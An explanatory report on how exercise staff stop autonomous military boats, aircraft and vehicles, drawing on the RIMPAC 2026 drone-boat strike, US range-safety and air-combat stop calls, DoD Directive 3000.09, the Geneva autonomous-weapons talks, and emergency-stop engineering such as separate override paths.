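# How People Halt Autonomous Military Systems During Exercises

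## The steps between noticing a danger and a halted machine

An autonomous system is a machine that, once someone has activated it, carries out some of its tasks without further human input. Armed forces now use such machines in exercises, including boats that steer themselves, aircraft that fly search patterns alone, vehicles that find their own way across a training area, and weapons that can pick out a target. Sometimes the people running an exercise need a machine to stop, perhaps because a fishing boat has strayed into its path. Somebody then has to override it by giving a command that replaces or cancels what the system would otherwise do.

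Stopping a machine takes six steps. Someone has to notice the danger, decide that it calls for a stop, have the authority to order one, and send the command, for example by pressing a red button. The machine then has to receive the command and act on it, and finally it has to reach a safe state, which is the condition its designers intend it to enter after a stop.

### What counts as autonomous

Governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems for their international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes similar confusion about the American push to put AI into weapons. The closest thing to a settled definition is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs how the US military designs, tests and uses such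 weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*). The operator is the service member or contractor who controls or supervises the system.

Under this wording, a weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it, for example with a stop button. The directive calls such weapons "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". A homing missile that steers itself to a target picked by a person is only semi-autonomous, because the person selected the target.

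The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides remotely, DefenseScoop reported. The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters for exercises because an autonomous patrol boat without weapons can still run somebody down in a crowded anchorage.

The definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That period ended in early September, so the 2023 wording may have been replaced. The paper also argues for widening the definition to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. If the definition is widened in this way, "stopping the weapon" could mean halting a program that sends targets to many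 machines at once.

Two stock phrases describe how closely a person supervises. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to start or approve an action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quoted the new text. Its drafters describe today's systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and foresee others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The second arrangement is supervision on the loop in all but name. (A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.)

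For anyone who may have to stop a machine, the important difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator freezes, looks away or loses track of the situation, the weapon does not fire if they are in the loop, but the attack goes ahead if they are on the loop. One machine can combine the two, with software steering under supervision and a person approving each shot.

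### The drone boat at RIMPAC 2026

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which arrangement a crew was using. Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) is a naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii every two years. In 2026 it involved thirty nations and more than 30,000 people. On 17 July, ships and aircraft took turns firing at the retired amphibious assault ship USS *Peleliu* until it sank. The weapons included a small uncrewed boat carrying explosives.

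The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. It is about 16 feet long, carries up to 1,000 pounds and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the boat blew a substantial hole in the hull at the waterline while a second GARC filmed. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) reports that both boats detonated. The account with one explosion looks better supported, because an unnamed source familiar with the event gave the same version to The War Zone's *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026).

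Accounts differ on who was driving. The Navy's own account, DVIDS's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026), says that after the launch at sea, operators took control from a centre at the Pacific Missile Range Facility, on the island of Kauai. Working from beyond line of sight, they carried out the transit, identified the target and attacked it, with a sailor, Logan Moore, "at the helm". Naval News likewise called the boats "Navy-piloted". But the source who spoke to The War Zone said that the attacking boat used a "full autonomy package", the Lattice software made by the defence company Anduril.

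These accounts can all be true. Military Times explained that operators can drive a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, so Moore may have steered the whole way or assigned the hulk as a target and let the software steer the boat to it. If he steered, the boat was in effect a remotely guided munition, which the directive does not cover. If he assigned the target, the boat was semi-autonomous. Nothing in the public record suggests that software chose the *Peleliu* as the target, which an autonomous weapon system in the American sense would have done. The evidence is thin on both sides, though. It consists of a Navy press release that never mentions autonomy software and one anonymous source who did not spell out what the software did.

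If Moore was steering by hand, he could have turned the wheel to call the boat off, but if software was steering, a command from shore would have had to interrupt it. Neither the Navy's release nor the press coverage describes how the crew would have interrupted the software.

### Exercises, tests and operations

An exercise trains people, a test produces data about a machine, and an operation pursues a real objective, in combat or otherwise. The three are separate in principle, but exercises and tests now overlap at RIMPAC. *5 Naval Capability Demonstrations at RIMPAC 2026* (Collins, 2026) counts 40 experimentation initiatives in the 2026 exercise, and Naval News reported that RIMPAC is now also an operational test event. The attack on the *Peleliu* used the same boat to give a new unit practice and to give the Navy information about a weapon.

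On 12 July, five days before the *Peleliu* sank, US forces used a different type of drone boat, the Saronic Corsair, against Iranian targets. The War Zone described this as the first American use of such boats as offensive weapons in combat. Cancelling an attack like that may give the enemy a second chance, a risk that doesn't exist in an exercise.

Planners of an exercise try to contain the hazard before anyone launches anything. The *Peleliu* sank more than 50 nautical miles off Kauai, and a sinking exercise starts only after a survey of the area for people, vessels, aircraft and marine species, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *U.S., partner nations conduct SINKEX during RIMPAC 26* (2026). Anyone who remains near the machine is friendly, which makes it worse to let a mistake continue, and is not on guard against the machine as an enemy crew would be.

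These are all reasons to stop early during an exercise, on weaker evidence of danger than a commander would want in battle. But a halt can deprive a unit of its only chance to practise, or spoil a data set that engineers have waited months for. RIMPAC is held every two years, with allies watching, and Moore spoke of a "tremendous amount of preparation". People under that sort of pressure can talk themselves into letting a machine run for another minute.

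### The people around the machine

Several people may have some authority over a single boat. The commander is responsible for the forces and the mission. At RIMPAC 2026, Vice Admiral Jeff Jablon of the US Navy was the commander, and Rear Admiral Inho Kim of the South Korean navy led the maritime component under him. The exercise director starts, pauses and ends the exercise. A range safety officer keeps hazards inside the limits of a test or firing range and can stop activity there, even if the training is going well.

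The operator is usually the only one of these people at the controls. The US Navy has created an enlisted speciality for the job, the robotics warfare specialist, and Moore is one. Contractors are often nearby, since the firms that build the boat and its software know best how either will respond to an unusual command. Sometimes a contractor is the operator. The rules of each exercise determine which of these people may order a stop and whose order prevails.

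### One boat, six steps

In a hypothetical exercise, a drone boat like the one at RIMPAC carries a live charge towards a hulk at 22 knots, covering a nautical mile in under three minutes. An operator in a control room ashore has assigned the hulk as the target, and software is steering the drone. A fishing boat then motors out from behind the hulk.

1. Someone notices. The operator might see the fishing boat on the drone's camera, or the crew of a patrol aircraft might see it from above. But the hulk is large and the camera sits close to the water, and by the time the fishing boat clears the hulk's stern the operator may be looking at another screen.
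2. Someone decides that this is a danger. The operator does see a small craft, takes it for one of the exercise's own safety boats, and expects it to turn away.
3. The person who has decided has the authority to act, or can reach someone who has. Suppose a contractor's engineer spots the mistake. She believes that only the range safety officer may halt a live run, and the radio channel is busy.
4. Someone sends the command. The operator is responsible for two boats that afternoon and sends the stop to the wrong one.
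5. The machine receives the command and acts on it. Swell blocks the antenna for a few seconds and the message never arrives. (It could also arrive and have no effect, if the programmers ranked it below the task in progress.)
6. The machine reaches a safe state. The engine cuts out as designed, but the charge is still armed, and the boat drifts on towards the people whom the stop was meant to protect.

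What counts as safe at the sixth step depends on the machine, because a boat can sit still in the water but an aircraft that cuts its engine falls.

Every step has to work, so the whole chain is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and the steps failed independently, all six would succeed in about 74% of runs (0.95^6). At 99% per step, the figure would be about 94%. These numbers are invented for illustration, and assuming independence probably makes the chain look somewhat less reliable than it is. A tired operator is likely to do badly at both noticing and deciding on the same day, so for the same success rate at each step, the failures fall in fewer runs and more runs succeed. Even so, the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step. Delays also add up, since each step uses some of the three minutes.

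The first four steps take place among people, before any signal has left the control room. A crew that checks its stop button every morning tests the fifth step, and perhaps the sixth if somebody also watches what the boat does next. That check is useful, but it doesn't test whether the engineer in the third step would have spoken up. Designers can bypass the people for some dangers, for instance by programming a boat to halt by itself at the edge of a set area. Such a rule only covers dangers that somebody foresaw, and it would not have covered the fishing boat, which was well inside the area.

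### What exactly stops

"Stop" can mean at least five things, so the person who gives the order and the person who carries it out need to have the same one in mind.

The narrowest halt cancels one engagement. The imagined boat breaks off its run at the hulk but stays under way and under control, and the operator can send it in again ten minutes later. Under the American directive, a weapon must end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the limits its commander intended. Cancelling an engagement is separate from halting the vehicle when the weapon is a gun or missile launcher, but the two nearly coincide for an explosive boat, because the boat is the munition and its approach is the attack.

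Pausing the machine goes a little further. The boat stops or circles but keeps its task in memory, so a single command resumes it. This is useful when a hazard will soon pass, but a careless click can also restart the attack.

Disabling the machine removes that possibility. The operator shuts down the engine or the weapon so that somebody must deliberately restore it, perhaps by going out to the boat. Other vessels must then avoid the disabled boat, and a crew may have to approach it while unsure of the state of the charge. If the range safety officer wants the boat disabled but the operator hears "stop" and only pauses it, both may believe for some time that the danger is over.

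The exercise director can also suspend or end the exercise. The order covers everyone taking part, and it is usually enough for crewed ships, because the people on board hear it and cease fire. An autonomous system, such as a boat following a radar contact, is unaffected until its own operator turns the radio announcement into a command and transmits it. With twenty such machines at sea, operators must complete the last three steps of the chain twenty times to end the exercise.

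The broadest stop is a stand-down, an ordered halt to a whole activity while somebody reviews its safety. After the near miss with the fishing boat, a commander might keep every autonomous boat of the type involved in harbour for a week or for months. A stand-down prevents further launches but does little to protect people in the path of a boat already at sea. It lasts until someone with the authority to lift it is satisfied that the fault, human or mechanical, will not recur.

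## Who may order a stop in an exercise, and what the rules require

The procedures that determine who may order a stop in an exercise long predate autonomous systems. Armed forces developed them for people holding rifles or flying aircraft. Newer rules cover what a machine's designers must let an operator switch off, and what a weapon must do when it cannot finish an attack within its commander's limits. Different offices wrote the two sets of rules for different purposes, so whoever runs an exercise with autonomous systems has to combine them.

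### Cease fire on an Army range

On American land ranges the main text is the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025), a joint regulation of more than 300 pages that took effect on 23 June 2025. It replaced the previous regulation and also DA PAM 385-63, the pamphlet that went with it. Under the new text a unit commander appoints two people for each firing exercise. The officer in charge answers for the whole event and decides when it is safe to fire. The range safety officer checks the weapons, the ammunition and the danger zone, and must "order immediate cease-fire or check-fire when any unsafe condition occurs". (A check-fire, a term from the artillery, is a temporary halt.)

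This is a duty, and it leaves the safety officer little discretion. The word "any" sets a low threshold, and the clause does not require the officer in charge to agree to the order. The safety officer must also be physically present at the training site and, with a few exceptions for aviation and artillery, may have no other job that day. Being present is easy on a rifle range. It is harder when a boat leaves a pier, takes its orders from a control room and attacks a hulk 50 miles out, because a safety officer at the pier, in the control room or near the hulk cannot see the other two places.

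Local rules can let anyone call a stop. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief*, for a range at the US Military Academy, says anyone who sees an unsafe act can call "cease-fire". Each shooter must then straighten the trigger finger, put the weapon on safe and wait for instructions, and nobody may go forward of the firing line unless the range safety officer tells them to. Rules for a small indoor range are weak evidence about a brigade's live-fire exercise, but Army training ranges also commonly let anyone call a cease-fire.

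The drill relies on the person who hears the call also holding the weapon, but no one holds a gun mounted on an autonomous vehicle. The regulation has no chapter on such vehicles. Its headings on uncrewed machines cover unmanned aircraft and "trackless mobile infantry targets", the wheeled robot dummies that Marines shoot at.

A rule for lasers may be a useful model for autonomous systems. The range safety officer must stop laser operations immediately if communications fail or anyone loses positive control of the beam, even if nobody is in danger yet. An exercise director could require the same stop when a drone boat's operator is no longer sure what the boat is doing.

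Before firing begins, the safety officer reports to the officer in charge that the checks are complete. The officer in charge must then judge that it is safe to fire and get final clearance from range operations, the office that controls the installation's ranges (Marines call it range control). The regulation's chapter on responsibilities has no separate procedure for resuming after a cease-fire, so firing presumably resumes the same way, with the same people agreeing.

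### Knock it off and terminate

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets out two calls that military pilots use to stop practice combat. "Knock it off" ends the whole scenario for everyone in it. The grounds for calling it include a dangerous situation, a stray aircraft that makes the mission unsafe, bad weather, a malfunction that affects safety, and loss of situational awareness, meaning that somebody no longer reliably knows where everyone is. The call also applies when the training has achieved its aims or no longer can.

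Every participating aircraft must then do four things:

1. Acknowledge by call sign, in turn, like a roll call. In a large exercise the flight leads answer on the main frequency and their wingmen answer on their own.
2. Stop manoeuvring tactically.
3. Move clear of the other aircraft and climb or descend to a safe altitude.
4. Deal with whatever caused the call, and get verbal clearance before resuming.

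The flight lead, the mission commander, the exercise director or a representative must give clearance before the scenario can restart with the call "fight's on". Crews carrying live missiles must also check that the master arm switch is off and report "weapons safe" before each new set-up.

"Terminate" is a narrower call that stops manoeuvring with one aircraft, or in one part of a larger fight, when safety of flight is not at stake. It may be used, for instance, when someone has crossed the boundary of the area. A pilot can give it over the radio or by rocking the wings. In a large scenario nobody has to answer a roll call, but the leaders of the affected aircraft must make sure their pilots comply.

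The Air Force names the people who can clear a restart after a knock-it-off, but its paragraph on the two calls does not specify who may make them. The grounds for making the calls suggest that any participant may. Often only the pilot can report his own loss of situational awareness, and a rule requiring him to ask a superior first would defeat the purpose of the call.

Some exercises include mock enemies who jam or fake radio messages. The manual forbids them from ever using "knock it off" as a trick. Crews who trained with fake stop calls would learn to doubt real ones. The mock enemies also may not jam the designated safety frequencies, and they must stop transmitting when they hear "safety, safety" so that the message can get through. Where the opposing sides talk on separate frequencies, controllers must pass every knock-it-off and terminate call to both sides immediately.

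When a pilot in a cockpit answers the roll call, the others know that the person flying the aircraft has heard the order. For an uncrewed aircraft, a remote crew answers from the ground. In the six-step chain, that answer shows that the order has reached the operator but not that the machine has received it, so the aircraft may still be carrying on.

The manual's rules for ground lasers let aircrews stop equipment that other people operate. Training ranges use these lasers to simulate a threat to aircraft. If a beam endangers a flight, the crew calls "dazzle off" and every emitter must stop operating. Emitter operators must have radios tuned to the aircrews' safety frequency, and they must also stop for every knock-it-off or terminate call. A similar rule could let the crews of nearby ships order an operator ashore to stop a boat.

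### Many may stop, few may restart

In both services, stopping is easier than restarting. On an Army range, one safety officer can halt firing, and some local rules let anyone do so. Starting requires the safety officer's checks, a decision and a clearance. A pilot can stop without permission but needs permission to resume after a knock-it-off.

In an exercise, a needless stop usually wastes only time, so it makes sense to let many people stop a run and few restart it. Suppose three people watch a run, and each would spot a given danger 70% of the time. If they notice independently, at least one of them spots it in about 97% of cases (1 − 0.3^3). More watchers also means more false alarms. If each calls a needless stop in 2% of runs, almost 6% of runs stop for nothing. Now suppose two people must agree to a restart, and each would wrongly pass an unsafe range one time in ten. If they judge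 independently, both make the mistake only one time in a hundred. These figures are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller if people's mistakes overlap, since three people watching the same video feed will tend to miss the same things.

But the pattern doesn't clearly hold for "terminate", because the Air Force lists no one whose clearance a pilot needs afterwards. One of its bad-weather rules lets pilots who have exceeded a bank or pitch limit terminate, recover and carry on by themselves. That seems reasonable for a minor breach that the pilot can see and correct, but less so for a machine that has left its area for reasons nobody understands. An exercise that used "terminate" for both would allow the same quick restart after each.

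The number of people who may clear a restart can be large. The Air Force's list runs from the exercise director down to a flight lead, and a big exercise has many flight leads. The manual does not rank the people on the list, so if a flight lead has cleared his own aircraft and the exercise director still wants a halt, the exercise's own instructions must specify whose decision stands.

Neither rulebook would have governed the boat that hit the *Peleliu*. The Army and Marine regulation covers those services' ranges and training, and the Air Force manual covers aircrews and the controllers who work with them. A naval exercise with thirty nations needs its own agreement on who can stop which activities. The American texts show what two well-practised institutions chose, but they don't establish that every navy does the same.

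### The safety officer, the commander and the contractor

A safety officer's authority to call a cease-fire comes from his appointment rather than his rank, so he can be junior to the people whose exercise he halts. For live fire by a company or smaller unit, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps accept a sergeant first class as officer in charge and a staff sergeant as range safety officer. For combined-arms live fire by a battalion or larger force, the officer in charge must be at least a major, but the safety officer can be a sergeant first class.

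Commanders still have considerable influence. Unit commanders choose the safety officer, and the officer in charge briefs him on his duties and later decides whether firing is safe again. But the installation's range authorities issue the clearance to fire and oversee or run the certification of both officers. The installation's commander can also empower them to suspend the range privileges of anyone who wilfully breaks the rules. A battalion commander who ignored a cease-fire would therefore have to answer to an office outside his command. A staff sergeant has the power to call a cease-fire on a major who is running late, but it is harder to say whether he would use it.

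The safety officer for a combined-arms exercise doesn't have to be qualified on every weapon in it, but has to supervise other safety officers who are. The regulation requires those officers to have trained on the weapon within the past year. Such people are easy to find for a rifle or a mortar, but there may be nobody in uniform who meets the requirement for a prototype drone boat, and the best-informed person present may work for the manufacturer.

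With the approval of the senior or installation commander, a contractor, such as a company's engineer, may serve as range safety officer and have the power to stop the firing. The officer in charge, who decides whether it is safe to fire, cannot be a contractor because federal rules reserve some kinds of work for government personnel.

The regulation has no special category for a contractor who operates an autonomous machine, but its rules bind civilians and contractors who work on the ranges, so such an operator must obey a cease-fire like anyone else. The U.S. Air Force applies its own training rules to the companies it hires to fly against its pilots. Where participants' rules conflict, everyone follows the most restrictive one. The engineer in the fishing-boat example thought that only the range safety officer could halt a live run. On a range where anyone may call a cease-fire, she would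 have been wrong, and someone would have needed to tell her so beforehand.

The Army and Marine regulation applies to training on a test range but not to tests there, and commands that own test ranges must write their own safety standards. An exercise such as RIMPAC combines training and testing. The participants should agree before the launch which rules apply, because the two sets may give different people the authority to call a stop.

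### What the American directive requires of a weapon

The rules so far depend on the machine stopping when its operator tells it to. In American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the requirements for the machine itself. The clauses below come from the 2023 version, which was due for an update in September 2026.

Three of its requirements bear directly on stopping:

- **Switching functions off.** The interface must "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".
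- **Feedback.** The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine.
- **Limits on an engagement.** The limits within which a weapon must finish an engagement, or else end it or ask an operator, include a time and an area.

The clause on switching off is looser than a requirement for a stop button. It covers "system functions" in general, sets no maximum time between the command and the halt, and doesn't specify that deactivation must work during an attack. A checklist for disarming the weapon on deck could count as a clear procedure, though it wouldn't help once the boat had left.

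An operator who sends a stop needs to know whether it worked. The directive leaves the details of this feedback to the designers. A range safety officer deciding whether to let a rescue boat approach would find a screen that showed "stop received, engine off, charge disarmed" much more useful than one that showed only "stop sent".

The clause on limits protects people even when no operator is paying attention, because the weapon must act on those limits without being told. How well it protects them depends on the limits the commander set. A boat allowed an hour and ten square miles could stay within both limits and still hit a trawler.

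The directive sets a stronger requirement for weapons it calls operator-supervised. Operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed, which is close to a real power to stop. However, American policy does not rule out autonomous weapons that nobody supervises in this way. Every weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. The directive therefore does not always require a human in the loop, or even on the loop.

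For weapons that use AI, the directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This comes closer than the interface clause to covering a machine that goes wrong after launch, but it does not specify who must deactivate the machine or how quickly.

The testing rules give a safety officer grounds to ask for a new test when a software change could affect the stop command. Engineers can describe a machine as a set of operating states, such as "transit", "attack" and "hold", with a table showing which state can follow which. The directive calls this table a state transition matrix. A stop command moves the machine from whatever state it is in to a safe one. Changes to the matrix may require fresh testing of the whole system, and any software change after initial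 operational testing must be checked to make sure critical safety features have not got worse. For example, a contractor who updates the steering software the night before an exercise could break the transition from "attack" to "hold" without touching the stop button.

Senior review is a weaker protection for exercises. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive defines fielding as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so a weapon can take part in an exercise before the second review. In that review, officials would check that operators can readily understand the weapon's controls and have clear procedures for deactivating it. An early prototype could in principle appear before either review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which may include the *Peleliu* boat, are exempt from both.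 The directive's general design rules still apply to weapons in exercises, but an independent senior official may not have confirmed that the designers followed them.

### The Political Declaration

The United States promoted the idea of deactivation to other states in February 2023, when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty states have since endorsed the declaration, committing themselves to safeguards against failures in military AI. These include the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system, when it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration clearly draws on the Pentagon's ethical principles.

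Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration covers military AI in general, including software that helps people make decisions. It therefore applies to the unarmed patrol boats that the directive leaves out, if AI steers them.

The declaration is also much weaker. It is not legally binding, and it gives deactivation only as an example, so a state could keep the commitment with some other safeguard. It doesn't set up an inspector or a test either. If an ally has signed it, an exercise director has a reason to ask how that ally's boat can be switched off, but the director still needs to hear the answer and watch a demonstration.

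### The text agreed in Geneva

The wider international argument over lethal autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and they decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a ban, quotes the instructions to the states' Group of Governmental Experts, which were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the states had until September to agree on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later.

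Describing the weapons took years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the American definition. The draft puts the opening words on scope in square brackets and states that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

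Much of the difficulty lay in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates were already arguing over its meaning a year before the deadline, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. Governments can defend this as realistic because a missile defence gun on a ship and a drone searching a town need different supervision, but critics see it as a loophole. Many campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control", and the title of a side meeting at the final session included the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

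The draft report's wording stayed open until the last week of the session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a proposal from the chair, dated 31 August, for a single paragraph. A revised draft of the full report followed on 3 September, one day before the session ended. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaign groups were already criticising the leading countries for moving too slowly, although nobody had yet published the text.

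According to a United Nations transcript of the group's first session of 2026, the chair said that he did not intend the text to include recommendations and that the Review Conference would decide the way forward. That conference met in Geneva in November, and its last session ran overnight into Saturday the 21st. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

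Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Russian objections defeated the push, according to a Guardian account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States and Israel also objected, while about 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to a Reuters account carried in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States and Russia have argued for years that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, called the outcome of the talks a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" while admitting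 its limits.

Her description is defensible, since the old group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new group's is to elaborate the instrument itself. But decisions still require consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block it again in 2028.

None of this creates a new obligation for an exercise director in 2027. The talks concern how weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict, which does not govern a practice attack on an empty hulk. A future instrument could still matter indirectly, because a navy required to build a means of human control into its combat boats would take the same boats to exercises.

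### Control, judgment or command

The dispute over wording affects whether a weapon needs a stop function. If the law requires human control, and control means being able to intervene after launch, a weapon out of radio contact does not comply unless it can halt by itself. If the law requires only human judgment, a commander can comply before launch by setting an area and a time limit and accepting responsibility for the result. The American directive uses "judgment" for its general standard, and the phrase debated in Geneva included both "judgment" and "control".

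A third suggestion is to speak of human "command". Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, has used "meaningful human command" to describe people authorising a machine's actions in advance, much as a patient signs instructions for future medical care. The idea appeals to armed forces because commanders already set their subordinates an aim and limits, delegate the rest and remain responsible. Commanders also have long experience of doing this when communications fail or events move too fast for anyone to approve each step.

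The analogy is weak in one respect, however. A lieutenant can be punished, and he can also notice that the situation has changed, ask what his commander wanted, or refuse an order. A machine may not do those last three things reliably, and its instructions can't mention a fishing boat that appears unexpectedly after they are written. "Command" describes well who answers for the machine, but somebody must still be able to reach it, so an exercise plan that replaced "control" with "command" would need a separate line naming the person with the stop button.

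## Emergency stops, flight termination and safe states

Most principles for stopping a machine safely come from factories, and designers of military robots have adapted them for vessels, aircraft and explosive weapons.

### Stop categories from the factory

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0: the motors lose power at once, and the machine coasts to rest or brakes without power.
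- Category 1: the motors keep their power while the machine slows down under control, then lose it once the machine is still.
- Category 2: the machine slows down under control and the motors keep their power afterwards.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. A robot arm holding a heavy load may drop or swing it if the power is cut suddenly, so category 1 suits it better than category 0. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses, because it leaves the machine powered, and a fault or stray command can start it moving again.

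ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, adds two rules that are important for autonomous systems. An emergency stop must take precedence over every other function in every operating mode. Resetting it must not restart the machine, so someone has to release the button by hand and then give a separate start command. The hardware therefore enforces what armies and air forces teach their people, which is to make stopping easy and restarting deliberate.

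The stop circuit is usually wired with the same caution. Current flows through it during normal operation, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut cable also breaks it, so damage to the wiring halts the machine instead of leaving it without a working stop. The drawback is that the machine occasionally halts unnecessarily.

These standards assume that a machine is safest without power and that people are within reach of the button. Neither is true of a drone boat 50 miles offshore. Factory engineers also treat the emergency stop as a backup to fences and guards, because it does nothing until someone notices the danger. At a sinking exercise, the closest equivalent to a fence is the survey that clears the area before the launch.

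### A wireless stop for a ground robot

A driverless truck needs a stop button that works from a distance. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, used one at its Grand Challenge, two desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. The teams could not steer their vehicles during the race. DARPA officials followed in chase vehicles and could switch each robot between three modes by radio. "Run" let it drive itself. "Pause" made it brake and wait with its engine running. "Disable" shut the engine down and applied the brakes, and somebody had to go to the vehicle to restart it.

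Designs differ, but a wireless stop with these three modes can work as follows:

1. The transmitter sends a "run" message several times a second while its switch is set to run.
2. A receiver on the vehicle checks that each message comes from the right transmitter and is recent.
3. While good messages keep arriving, the receiver holds an electrical relay closed. The relay supplies the ignition and keeps the brakes off against the force of a spring.
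4. If an official selects "pause", the receiver tells the vehicle's controller to brake. The relay stays closed, so the engine keeps running.
5. If the official selects "disable", the relay opens. The engine loses its ignition and the spring applies the brakes, whatever the driving software is doing at the time.
6. Somebody walks up to the vehicle, checks it, resets the receiver and starts the engine.

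Pause is close to a category 2 stop, and disable, in this design, is close to category 0. Pause needs a working controller, but disable needs only a relay and a spring, so an official who selects pause and sees the robot keep rolling should select disable immediately rather than try pause again.

DARPA used pause to manage traffic as well as to handle emergencies. In the 2005 race, officials paused H1ghlander, a Carnegie Mellon University robot, so that Stanford University's Stanley, which went on to win, could overtake it. People will use a stop early and often if it disrupts little and is easy to undo. If disable had been the only option, each halt would have meant sending someone across the desert to restart an engine, and officials might well have waited longer to stop a vehicle.

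The Virginia Tech thesis *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles* describes the same arrangement as an add-on kit for ground, air or surface vehicles, with a handheld transmitter, a receiver on the vehicle and three responses that the user defines. Letting users define the responses is useful because no single response suits both a truck and an aeroplane. However, the same switch position could brake one team's vehicle and kill the engine of another's, so an exercise director with several such kits on the range would need a written list of what each position does.

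### Why the stop needs its own path

Sending the stop command through the autonomy software can save weight and money, but a software fault can then disable the stop as well. Suppose the software freezes in 2% of runs, leaving the vehicle driving straight ahead. If the same software has to process the stop, the stop fails in all of those runs, or one run in 50. If the stop instead has its own receiver and relay, which also fail in 2% of runs but independently of the software, both fail together in only one run in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02). The numbers are invented, but they show why a mediocre separate path can be safer than an excellent one that shares the software's faults.

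The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) includes a design principle, or "precept", that whoever controls the machine must be able to abort its operations and return it to a safe state, "if possible". The guide also compares its precepts with more than 115 existing policy documents and standards, and reports that no department or service policy covered the abort precept.

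The successor, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), is much more specific about software. It says an operator should have an override that is distinct from manual control and separate from the AI software. The guide describes this override as a "back door" around any AI function that would otherwise prevent the abort, and says it may need a separate command pathway so that one fault cannot disable both the normal controls and the stop.

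Several of the Department of Defense's other recommendations bear on exercises:

- Engineers should test the change from each operating state to the safe one, as well as the stop switch itself.
- If a machine in a group ignores a stop sent to the whole group, the operator should be able to abort that machine individually.
- On a test range or in training, designers should consider letting more than one operator cease fire or abort.
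- Different machines should have common controls for functions such as manual override and ending the mission.

The third recommendation would give a range safety officer their own stop button, which is quicker than shouting to the operator. The fourth would help a crew that has to switch between two manufacturers' boats in an afternoon.

Another recommendation is that the machine should reject any command that is not valid for its current state and notify the operator that it has done so. This is sensible for a command to arm a weapon during maintenance, but it could also block an emergency stop. If engineers omit "stop" from the list of valid commands for the "attack" state, the machine will reject it. ISO 13850's rule on precedence prevents this by making the emergency stop valid in every mode.

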